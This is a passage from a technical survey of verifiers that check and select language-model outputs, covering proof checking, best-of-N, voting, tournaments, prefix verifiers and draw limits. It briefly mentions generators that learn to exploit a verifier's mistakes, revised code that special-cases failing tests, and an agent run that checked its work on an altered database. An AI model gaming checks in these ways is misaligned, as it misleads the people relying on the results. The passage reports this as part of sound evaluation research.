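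The two kinds of error have different causes. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about steps that mathematicians conventionally omit. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 66% contained faulty reasoning and 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 seldom leaves its own proofs incomplete, so avoiding a fault and noticing it in other proofs seem to be partly separate skills. Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and checked proofs on 31 shared problems. Better provers also rejected more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49).

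Choosing a stricter way to combine verdicts can lower f. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and accepted a proof only if all eight of its independent checks did. This rule lowered f from 23% to 15%, while t fell only from 81% to 79%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test used only 94 proofs. If about half of them were invalid, the interval around 15% runs from roughly 7% to 28%. The team also says the test proofs were new to the verifier, but does not say whether the problems were. Having seen other proofs of the same problems would give the verifier an advantage.

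### Small verifiers and the choice of prompt

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were less accurate almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. The share of flawed proofs accepted (f) was on average 13.3 points higher for them, while the share of correct proofs rejected differed by only 1.1 points.

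Small models were also less consistent than large ones. When each proof was submitted three times with the same prompt, all three verdicts agreed up to about 25 percentage points less often. A single run over the suite therefore gives an unreliable estimate of a small verifier's accuracy.

The choice of prompt affected accuracy as much as the choice of model. A prompt for strict step-by-step grading made every model reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. In other cases, the verifier silently repaired a flawed proof and then accepted it. Naik and colleagues made use of this tendency with a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs.

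No single prompt caught every kind of error, so the team combined twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls accepted it. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than the frontier models achieved with a single prompt. Twelve calls to a small model may still cost less than one call to a frontier model. Because t and f depend on the model, prompt, reasoning effort and voting rule, the developer needs to measure them again after changing any of these.

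### What sixteen research proofs can show

Expert labels are hardest to get for research mathematics, so the test suites are tiny. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces FirstProofGradingBench, built from AI-written solutions to research problems. Mathematicians had refereed the solutions, and the benchmark includes only those on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, of which 3 are correct and 13 are flawed, with 24 distinct errors among them.

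In this method, a language model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks them one at a time. For example, an early result in an olympiad proof showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the set's nonzero elements had the same sign. The verifier caught the error when both statements were in one short module.

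On the 16 research proofs, GPT-5.5 with this method found 66% of the errors (its finding recall), and 77% of the problems it reported were real (its finding precision). A direct prompt found 54% of the errors with a precision of 76%. The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24. Even if every error were independent, the intervals for recall would be roughly 47–82% and 35–72%, which overlap widely. The suite is even weaker evidence about correct proofs, since a verifier that accepted all three in it could still wrongly reject more than half of such proofs in general.

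Barkallah and colleagues found a more convincing advantage on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the method caught more of the known errors and made fewer reports that matched no known error. It still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. The labels include only errors that authors disclosed, so some unmatched reports may be real errors, and the measured precision is a lower bound.

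Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used another very small suite, with 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. His agent has to write out each step in detail and justify every outside theorem it uses. It rejected all ten invalid proofs in three runs and accepted eight of the 11 valid ones. The three runs used the same ten invalid proofs, so they don't count as thirty independent trials, and zero errors is compatible with an f of up to about 26%. A simpler method that read the proof sentence by sentence accepted one of the ten invalid proofs, and both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

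Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked in one line to find flaws or gaps. He suspects the model had seen the publicly discussed problems during training.

### Opposite uses of "false positive"

The word "positive" changes meaning among the four studies of written proofs as well.

| Study | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Invalid proof accepted, f | Valid proof rejected, 1 − t |
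| Naik and colleagues; Sun | Valid proof rejected, 1 − t | Invalid proof accepted, f |
| Barkallah and colleagues | Reported error that isn't real | Real error not reported |

Kong and colleagues find too many false positives and Naik and colleagues too many false negatives, but both findings mean that verifiers accept flawed proofs, because the two papers define the positive class differently. Balanced accuracy and Balanced F1 are the same under either definition, but precision and recall change, so a reader has to check which class is positive before comparing them. Barkallah and colleagues also count individual errors in most of their results, and those figures can't be converted into t and f without more information.

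### An acceptance rule for selection

Someone who plans to trust accepted outputs should first decide what accepted accuracy, A, the application needs. Rearranging the formula for accepted accuracy gives the largest tolerable false acceptance rate:

f_max = a·t·(1 − A) / ((1 − a)·A)

The verifier is accurate enough to use if the upper end of the interval for f, calculated by resampling tasks, is below f_max. A cautious developer would use the lower ends of the intervals for a and t in the formula.

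For instance, if a = 0.3, t = 0.9 and A = 0.9, then f_max is 4.3%. The verifier that accepted 5 of 200 wrong candidates has a measured f of 2.5%, but it fails because its interval extends to 5.7%. If it had accepted 15 of 600, its measured f would be the same, but it would pass because the interval would end at 4.1%. Both intervals assume one wrong candidate per task. GPT-5.5 falls far short of this standard on proofs like those in VerifierBench. Its f was 27%, while f_max is about 9% for a generator that is right half the time.

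A verifier that fails the accuracy requirement can still be worth using to rank candidates when the system has to return one anyway. To justify this use, its choices on held-out tasks must be correct more often than the first answer or a majority vote, and the confidence interval for the difference must stay above zero. The system shouldn't present the chosen output as verified.

### An acceptance rule for user feedback

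A verifier used for feedback needs high enough precision, which is the share of its findings that are correct. To measure it, the developer runs the verifier on a random sample of ordinary outputs and has someone check whether each finding identifies a real problem for the right reason. The developer then compares the lower end of the confidence interval for precision with the lowest precision users will tolerate. If users will tolerate one half and 45 of 60 findings are correct, the interval is about 63–84% and the verifier passes. Findings from the same output tend to be right or wrong together, so here too the developer should compute the interval by resampling tasks.

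The verifier's finding recall has no fixed minimum, but it must be high enough to make the reports worth the time users spend reading them. If the tool also shows a "no problems found" badge, the badge implies that users can trust the output, so the rule for selection applies to it.

The result depends heavily on how often the generator's proofs are valid. Suppose GPT-5.5 keeps its VerifierBench error rates and reports one problem for each proof it rejects. On VerifierBench, it rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only about 55% of all invalid proofs were rejected for a correct reason. If half of the generator's proofs are valid, about 58% of GPT-5.5's reports correctly identify an error. If 90% are valid, that share drops to about 21%, and GPT-5.5 would fail the same test.

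## Selecting and steering outputs with the verifier

Once a verifier is accurate enough, a system still needs a rule for turning its scores into an answer. Suppose a user asks in how many ways five people can sit at a round table if only their left and right neighbours matter. The correct answer is 24. The generator draws five candidates in this order, and a learned verifier scores each one between 0 and 1:

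| Draw | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.10 |

The answer 120 comes from counting rotations of the same seating separately, and 12 comes from treating mirror images as the same. The two candidates that end in 12 have very different scores because the verifier evaluates the whole solution, and one wrong argument can look much better than another.

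### Best-of-N, rejection sampling and weighted voting

Best-of-N is the simplest rule:

1. Draw N candidates.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Here best-of-N returns 12. It takes N generator calls and N verifier calls, but these can run in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for one candidate. Best-of-N suits tasks where the system has to return something and the verifier ranks candidates well. It can return a bad candidate if the verifier overrates just that one.

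Rejection sampling looks at one candidate at a time:

1. Draw a candidate and score it.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, return the candidate and stop.
3. Otherwise, draw again until the number of draws reaches a fixed limit.
4. If no candidate has passed by then, return nothing.

With a threshold of 0.75, the system rejects the first candidate, returns 120 and never draws the other three. With a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of five, it returns nothing, which is the right outcome if a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

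The cost depends on p, the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate, which is a·t + (1 − a)·f. With a limit of L draws,

average number of draws = (1 − (1 − p)^L) / p

For the earlier generator and verifier with a = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, p is 0.34. With a limit of five draws, the system makes about 2.6 on average and returns nothing 13% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so most of the empty results will be on the hard ones. Rejection sampling works best with an exact checker, since no later candidate can be better than one that has already passed. The user may wait longer, though, because the draws happen one after another.

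Weighted voting combines the scores with the agreement between candidates:

1. Draw N candidates and score each one.
2. Group the candidates whose final answers are equivalent.
3. Add up the scores in each group and return the answer with the highest total.

The totals are 1.30 for 24, 1.00 for 12 and 0.80 for 120, so weighted voting returns 24. An unweighted vote would have tied 24 with 12. Weighted voting requires the same work as best-of-N, plus a comparison of the answers. It suits questions with short final answers but is little use for programs or proofs, because two correct ones rarely match.

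Weighted voting picks the right answer in this example, but it would fail if most candidates shared a mistake. Best-of-N could still find a single correct candidate in that case. Voting also depends on recognising equivalent answers. If the fourth candidate had written "4!" and the program had not matched it with 24, the answer 12 would have won. Kim, Jang and colleagues found in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) that both kinds of voting get significantly worse as the program that compares answers makes more errors.

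### Scoring candidates together

In weighted voting, the verifier scores each candidate separately, and agreement between candidates is taken into account only afterward. Kim and colleagues trained a small verifier that processes all the candidates for a question together before scoring any of them. It receives the generator's internal activations for each final answer and the share of candidates that agree with that answer. A single transformer layer combines each answer's activations with information from its own solution, from candidates with an equivalent answer, and from the whole set. The verifier gives equivalent answers the same score.

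The generator was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from early 2025, and the test questions came from mathematics benchmarks and competitions. When selecting from 64 candidates, joint scoring improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines. Scoring 16 candidates took 0.006 seconds, while prompting a language model to compare the solutions and choose one took about 130 seconds. However, joint scoring requires the generator's activations, which companies don't normally expose through an API, and a new generator would need a newly trained verifier.

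A second version can stop generation early. Whenever a candidate's reasoning contains a marker such as "Wait", the system asks for the candidate's current answer on a side branch, and the verifier scores it. Once any answer's score passes a threshold, the system stops all the candidates and returns that answer. Kim and colleagues report that this reached the same accuracy as the baselines in less than half the time. Scoring intermediate answers gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one, so developers should choose the threshold with early stopping switched on.

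### Expected scores in LLM-as-a-Verifier

A verifier can't help choose between two candidates if it gives them the same score. This happens often when a language model rates long agent runs with whole numbers. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that an ordinary judge like this gave tied scores in 27% of its comparisons on Terminal-Bench.

Their method needs no training. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. A judge keeps only the most probable one, while LLM-as-a-Verifier calculates the average:

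expected score = p₁·1 + p₂·2 + … + p_G·G

where p_g is the probability of score g and G is the number of levels. Suppose the model gives one run a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and another run 55% and 45%. A judge scores both runs 5, but their expected scores are 4.70 and 4.55.

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, the agent stopped waiting and ran the original query on an altered copy of the database, so its comparison proved little. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, score this pair of runs 100 times.

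| Scoring | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking each tie with a coin toss would have put the successful run first about 56 times, so the probabilities did contain information about which run was better. But the expected score ranked the failed run higher in 23 to 31 of the 100 trials, which the ordinary judge never did.

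Some frontier models don't expose these probabilities, so the team had GPT-5.5 write its reasoning about both runs and passed this to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. With one judgement per pair, this method ranked the successful run higher in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But GPT-5.5 gave both runs the same score in 10.9% of pairs, and the team counted these ties as failures. Breaking them at random would have brought GPT-5.5 to about 80.4%, so the second model seems to have added nothing beyond breaking ties.

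### Repeated and decomposed judgements

Kwok and colleagues also average over K repeated judgements and C separate criteria. As with generative verifiers, repetition removes only errors that vary between judgements. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the run meets all the requirements, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether its logs contain signs of failure. Asking about each criterion separately makes the model less likely to judge the whole run by its most obvious feature.

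The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on 200 Terminal-Bench runs from several agent harnesses. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the verifier scored the successful run higher than a failed run at the same task.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finest score scale (G from 1 to 20) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeated judgements (K from 1 to 16) | 74.7% | 77.5% |
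| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Each change adds only a few points, and the gains overlap. Sixteen judgements also take sixteen times as much computation as one, whereas a finer scale adds almost none.

### The pivot tournament

LLM-as-a-Verifier reads two candidates in the same prompt, so a candidate's score can depend on its rival. A system that picks one of N candidates therefore has to run a tournament. Each comparison gives candidate i a fractional win over candidate j:

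win for i = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where R is the average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give wins of about 0.60 and 0.40, so a narrow victory counts for less than a clear one.

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows with N². The team's pivot tournament compares most candidates only with a few leaders:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with the next. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which evens out any bias towards one position.
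2. Rank the candidates by their average win and take the top k as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, skipping pairs from the ring.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average win over all its comparisons.

This takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows with N·k. For 20 candidates and three pivots, that is at most 74 comparisons instead of 190. For five candidates and two pivots, it saves only one or two of the ten comparisons, so the method is worth using mainly for large pools.

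Kwok and colleagues tested it with 20 runs of each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. The comparisons are totals over all tasks.

| Method | Comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Selection with a single pivot added 13 points. Comparing every pair took five times as many comparisons and added another 1.6 points, or fewer than two tasks. One pivot is probably enough for most uses.

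### What selection added on Terminal-Bench

The team's best-known result is 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, with the verifier choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs per task, all with the same harness. A single run solved 83.1% of the tasks, and perfect selection would have solved 92.1%. Of the 89 tasks, that is 74 for a single run, 77 with the verifier and 82 with perfect selection. The verifier therefore gained three of the eight additional tasks that perfect selection would have solved, and that gain could partly be luck.

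Kwok and colleagues also report a ceiling of 98.9%, based on pooled runs from every system on the public leaderboard. For 88 of the 89 tasks, at least one of those runs succeeded. Selecting among five GPT-5.5 runs could not reach this ceiling.

On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The selected attempts solved 78.2% of problems, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for perfect selection. But Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8%, so running all three models gained only 1.4 points over always using the best one. As with the OpenHands critic, some of the gain in a mixed pool may come from recognising the better model. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated patient records, selecting from five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

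These results require many verifier judgements. By default, the verifier judges each pair of candidates eight times on each of three criteria, for a total of 24 judgements. Comparing all ten pairs of five candidates would take 240 judgements per task, each covering two full agent runs. This is practical mainly because the verifier is a much smaller model than the generator.

### Using the same scores as a training reward

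Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as a reward to retrain the generator with reinforcement learning. In the first experiment, a robot-control model attempted a simulated task involving a ketchup bottle. The usual reward depended only on success. When the verifier's estimate of progress was added after each step, the model reached the same success rate with about 1.8 times fewer training steps. Its final success rate was 76%, compared with 69% without the extra reward.

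The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on competition mathematics. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions and learned from the differences between their rewards. If all 16 had the wrong answer, the usual reward gave it nothing to learn from, but the verifier could still rank their reasoning. This reduced the number of training steps needed by about 10%. The mathematics result averages three repetitions, compared with five for the robot experiment, so its smaller gain is less certain. Training can also teach the generator to exploit the verifier's mistakes, which can't happen when selecting from a fixed generator.

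### Checking partial outputs

All the selection rules so far wait for an answer, but a mistake in the first line of a long program can make the rest useless. A system can check partial outputs instead:

1. Draw one or more candidates for the next step, which may be a token, a line of code or an agent's action.
2. Have the verifier score the output so far with each candidate step added.
3. Keep the best step, or the first acceptable one, and continue from there.

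This suits long outputs whose mistakes show early. It takes more verifier calls, but it can save far more generator calls. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the saving can be, assuming a prefix verifier that accepts the beginning of an output exactly when some continuation would make it valid.

Suppose the only valid output is a string of D zeros and the generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rejection sampling on complete strings needs an average of 2^D attempts, each taking D generator calls, for a total of D·2^D. With a prefix verifier, the system redraws each wrong digit immediately and needs an average of two calls per digit, or 2D in total. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

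The team also proves that some tasks are intractable with only a check on the complete output. One proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a solver has to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a proposed choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers, but no known method finds a valid choice quickly for every list. A perfect prefix verifier makes the problem easy because the system can go through the list once, checking for each number whether a solution is still possible if it includes that number.

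The prefix verifier makes the task tractable by deciding whether a partial choice can still reach the total, which is about as hard as solving the problem itself. For many tasks, then, nobody can build a prefix verifier that is both perfect and fast, so developers train an approximate one.

Even a perfect prefix verifier can change how often different valid outputs appear. Suppose a model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and every three-digit binary string is valid except 111. The verifier accepts any first and second digit, because a 0 could still follow. After 11, it accepts only 0, so 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six valid strings an eighth. This matters to a user who wants a varied set of test cases, though not to one who needs a single correct proof.

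### Backtracking after a mistake

An approximate verifier may recognise a mistake only after several more tokens. By then, redrawing the last token doesn't help. Botta and colleagues let the system go back further:

1. Draw the next token and check the output so far.
2. If the verifier rejects it, delete the last B tokens.
3. Write B new tokens, choosing the generator's most probable token each time, and then continue drawing as before.
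4. After Q such deletions, finish without further checks.

The method generates at most Q·B extra tokens and checks each token while deletions remain. In one experiment, a small model had to complete strings of nested brackets from beginnings that had previously led it into errors. Ordinary sampling completed 33% correctly. Allowing up to four deletions of six tokens each raised accuracy to 92%.

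The gain was smaller on a more realistic task, in which CodeLlama, an open code model from 2023, had to write test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. Of the 800 test cases requested, the share that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. A perfect rule-based verifier reached only 71.9%, so the generator had become the limiting factor. The system could make only four deletions, and it did better when it saved them for clear mistakes, deleting text only if the verifier gave it less than a 10% chance of being correct, rather than less than 50%.

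### How small errors compound

If a system lets through an uncorrectable mistake in 1% of its steps, only about 37% of its 100-step outputs would be free of such mistakes (0.99¹⁰⁰). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that even errors that never produce an invalid output can build up.

In one example, a generator writes strings of *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The verifier should estimate the chance that a partial string will end up valid, but it overrates every string ending in *a* by a small factor, say 1.1. The system then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of ten letters, the difference is too small to notice. In a string of 10,000, the system writes about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many, so its outputs are easy to distinguish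 from a fair sample of valid strings.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, treats generation as a random walk that can move backwards as well as forwards:

1. Give each possible next token a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the verifier's estimate for the longer output.
2. Give deletion of the last token a weight equal to the verifier's estimate for the current output.
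3. With probability 1/2, stay put. Otherwise, choose a move with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After a set number of moves, return the output if it is complete, and start again if it isn't.

Suppose the verifier estimates the current output at 0.6. The generator gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the verifier estimates the resulting outputs at 0.1 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.06 and 0.12 for the two tokens and 0.6 for deletion, so when the system moves, it deletes the last token 77% of the time. The estimate of 0.6 was evidently too high, because the estimates for both continuations are much lower. An estimate consistent with them would have been 0.18, and the system would have deleted the token half the time.

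The algorithm visits an overrated partial output more often, but it also backs out of it more often, and these effects cancel. If the final check is exact and every intermediate estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the algorithm samples valid outputs in almost the correct proportions, even when the outputs are long. Without an exact final check, it can't get this close to the correct proportions, but its errors still don't build up with length.

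Backtracking takes many more moves. For outputs of H tokens, the number of moves in the basic version grows with H², and restarts raise this to H³. A thousand-token answer could take millions of moves, so practical use on long outputs would require moving in larger blocks. Rohatgi and colleagues say that the benefits in their experiments mostly required more computation. Their generators were also very small. When a model with half a billion parameters had to write sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from backtracking more coherent than those from blocking the letter at each token. Blocking can leave the generator halfway through a phrase that it can't finish naturally, whereas backtracking can remove the phrase.

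For agents, a system can check each action instead of each token. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash propose several actions at every step on Terminal-Bench and kept the one that LLM-as-a-Verifier scored highest. Success rose from 49.8% with one proposal per step to 54.3% with nine. Stopping a run because of its score is riskier, since a rising score is only weak evidence that the run will succeed. Scores tended to rise in failed runs too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between step number and score, compared with 0.85 in successful runs.

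### Returning the message to the generator

A verifier that explains its rejections can help the generator repair a candidate:

1. Draw a candidate and run every check.
2. If all the checks pass, return the candidate.
3. Otherwise, give the generator the candidate and the message from each failed check, and ask for a revision.
4. Run every check again, because a repair can break something that worked.
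5. After a fixed number of revisions, return nothing or start again with a new candidate.

Each revision takes another generator call and another round of checks, and these have to run one after another. The prompt also grows if it includes earlier attempts. Revision suits candidates that are nearly right and checks that report a specific fault, such as a unit test that shows the failing input, rather than only a score.

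There is less evidence for revision than for selection in this setting. The closest result is that GPT-4.1 improved when it ran AutoPyVerifier's checks on its own drafts, though part of that gain may come from rereading the drafts.

Revision also weakens the check, because a generator that has seen the failing input can add a special case for it without fixing the general mistake. The verifier's f may therefore be much higher on revised candidates than on first drafts, and developers should measure it separately for revised candidates. They can guard against special-casing by keeping some tests out of the messages and using them only for the final decision.

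### Dividing a fixed budget

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can use as much computing power as the generator. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on more candidates or on more checks. With S candidates and V written checks of each, the cost is

C = S·(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, and generating one solution costs 1. With checks twice as long as solutions, a budget of 65 pays for a majority vote among 65 candidates, for 13 candidates with two checks each, or for a single candidate with 32 checks, which leaves nothing to select.

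The team used the same 8-billion-parameter model to solve 128 competition problems and, after fine-tuning, to check the solutions. For the same number of candidates, selection with 32 checks per candidate beat majority voting. But when the computing power used for the checks is included, selection needed eight times as much as majority voting to match it. Selection eventually beat the best voting result by 3.8%, or about five of the 128 problems, but this took 128 times as much computing power.

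Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 candidates, so beyond that point extra compute helped only when it was used for checking. Checking also helped more on hard problems, where it improved on voting by as much as 30% in relative terms. A good verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears only once or twice among the candidates, which majority voting can't do.

Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of candidates (S) and the number of checks per candidate (V) as the compute budget (C) grows, but increasing S 1.5 to 2 times faster. They fit S to C^a and V to C^b, so this means that a is 1.5 to 2 times as large as b. If a were 0.6 and b 0.4, for example, a budget 16 times as large would allow about 5.3 times as many candidates and three times as many checks of each.

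These models are now old, and a stronger verifier would probably need fewer checks, so the factors of eight and 128 are unlikely to hold for current models. The result also comes from long written checks of answers to questions with a final answer. Majority voting is seldom an option for programs and proofs. If the verifier is a set of unit tests or a small scoring model, λ is close to 0, and almost the whole budget can go to generating candidates.

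## Deciding how many candidates to draw when the verifier makes mistakes

Each additional draw raises the chance of generating a correct candidate, but also the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. The best number of draws depends on the verifier's error rates, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The ceiling on a single task

On each draw of rejection sampling, the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability a·t, and its total chance of accepting is p = a·t + (1 − a)·f. The system therefore reaches draw k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding up the chances of accepting a correct candidate on each of L draws gives

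chance of returning a correct output = (1 − (1 − p)^L) · (a·t / p)

The first factor is the chance that the system returns anything within L draws. The second is accepted accuracy, which doesn't depend on L. More draws therefore make an empty result less likely but don't make the returned outputs more accurate. With unlimited draws, the chance of a correct output equals accepted accuracy, which is the maximum for that task.

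Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a result that gives the improvement over a single unfiltered candidate. In the notation used here, it is

a·(1 − a)·(t − f) / p

In the earlier example with a = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that is 49 percentage points. The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula either.

Calling the verifier several times on each candidate and taking a majority vote changes t and f, so it can raise or lower the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a paper from October 2026, gives two examples with a generator that is right 40% of the time. In both, a single call accepts about 47% of wrong candidates, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because with enough calls the vote accepts every candidate that a single call accepts more than half the time. In the first example, the verifier always accepts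 90% of correct candidates and never accepts the other 10%, so voting leaves t at 0.9 and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, the verifier accepts each correct candidate 60% of the time, so voting raises t from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Lee and colleagues argue that averaging repeated scores from one verifier leaves its balanced accuracy unchanged. They say this explains why Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that calling a strong verifier five times usually gave no better selections than calling it once.

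### Why a fourth draw can do harm

Most systems handle a mixture of tasks. Suppose that half the tasks are easy for the generator (a = 0.6), half are hard (a = 0.02), and the system has no way to distinguish them. The verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on both. A correct output scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0.

| Limit on draws | Payoff on easy task | Payoff on hard task | Mean payoff |
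|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.85 | −0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.86 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.86 | −0.69 | 0.09 |

The mean payoff peaks at three draws because most easy tasks have an accepted candidate by then. The verifier accepts 58% of the candidates for an easy task, so only 7% of easy tasks would reach a fourth draw. It accepts about 12% of the candidates for a hard task, so 69% of hard tasks would reach one. Draws after the third would therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks, where 84% of accepted candidates are wrong.

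An output that the verifier accepts on the first draw is correct 80% of the time. For outputs accepted on the second, third and fourth draws, this falls to 70%, 57% and 43%. If a wrong output does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, another draw is worthwhile only if an output accepted on that draw would be correct with probability above c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the break-even point is 50%, so the system should stop after three draws. With c = 2 it should stop after two, with c = 4 after one, and with c = 8 it shouldn't attempt these tasks.

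If wrong outputs carry no penalty, drawing more candidates always helps. The share of tasks with a correct output rises from 28% with one draw to 54% with unlimited draws. A benchmark that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer would show this rise but not the growing number of wrong outputs.

A system that could recognise hard tasks would do much better than one with a well-chosen limit. It could draw without limit on the easy tasks and return nothing on the hard ones, for a mean payoff of 0.43.

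A task is probably harder if the verifier rejects many draws before accepting one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on collecting solutions for training mathematical models, estimates a task's acceptance rate as 1/N if the first acceptance comes on draw N. The chance that the accepted solution is wrong is then about (1 − a)·f·N. With f = 0.01 and a first acceptance on draw 50, that is roughly one half, although a single acceptance gives only a crude estimate of the rate. Human experts rechecked accepted solutions and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated that share.

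### Evidence from programming tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short Python problems. Their verifier was the small set of tests that comes with HumanEval, and they used the much larger set in HumanEval+ to check whether accepted programs were really correct. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model. They left out 14 problems on which some programs passed the larger set but failed the smaller one, so the verifier never rejected a correct program (t = 1).

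One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Some other failures were debatable. For example, one program reported an error when given an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and the task description hadn't clearly ruled out reporting an error.

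Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and the error rate fell almost linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose. As a result, several weaker models could not match one unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, however many programs they wrote. The comparison leaves out problems for which a model never produced an accepted program. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 remaining problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

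The team suspects that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile code that happens to pass. At least part of the pattern would appear even if the tests caught the same proportion of every model's mistakes, because the team defines the false positive rate as the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which rises as a falls. This differs from f, the share of wrong programs that are accepted.

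Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1 and gave each wrong program that the verifier accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They shuffled the order of the 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the mean score for each limit on the number of draws. The best limit was often below ten, even though they left out the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

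As in the two-task example, the reason was that most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team summarised the problems as 58% easy, with a = 0.87, and 42% hard, with a = 0.13, and the tests had f = 0.25. With these figures, the best limit is three draws if the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two if it is 1 and one if it is 2.

The Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models were exceptions. The share of wrong programs among their accepted ones rose much more slowly with the number of draws, so the best limit on draws was much higher when accepting a wrong program did little harm. The team found no intuitive reason for this. GPT-4o was also an exception, in that extra draws made little difference.

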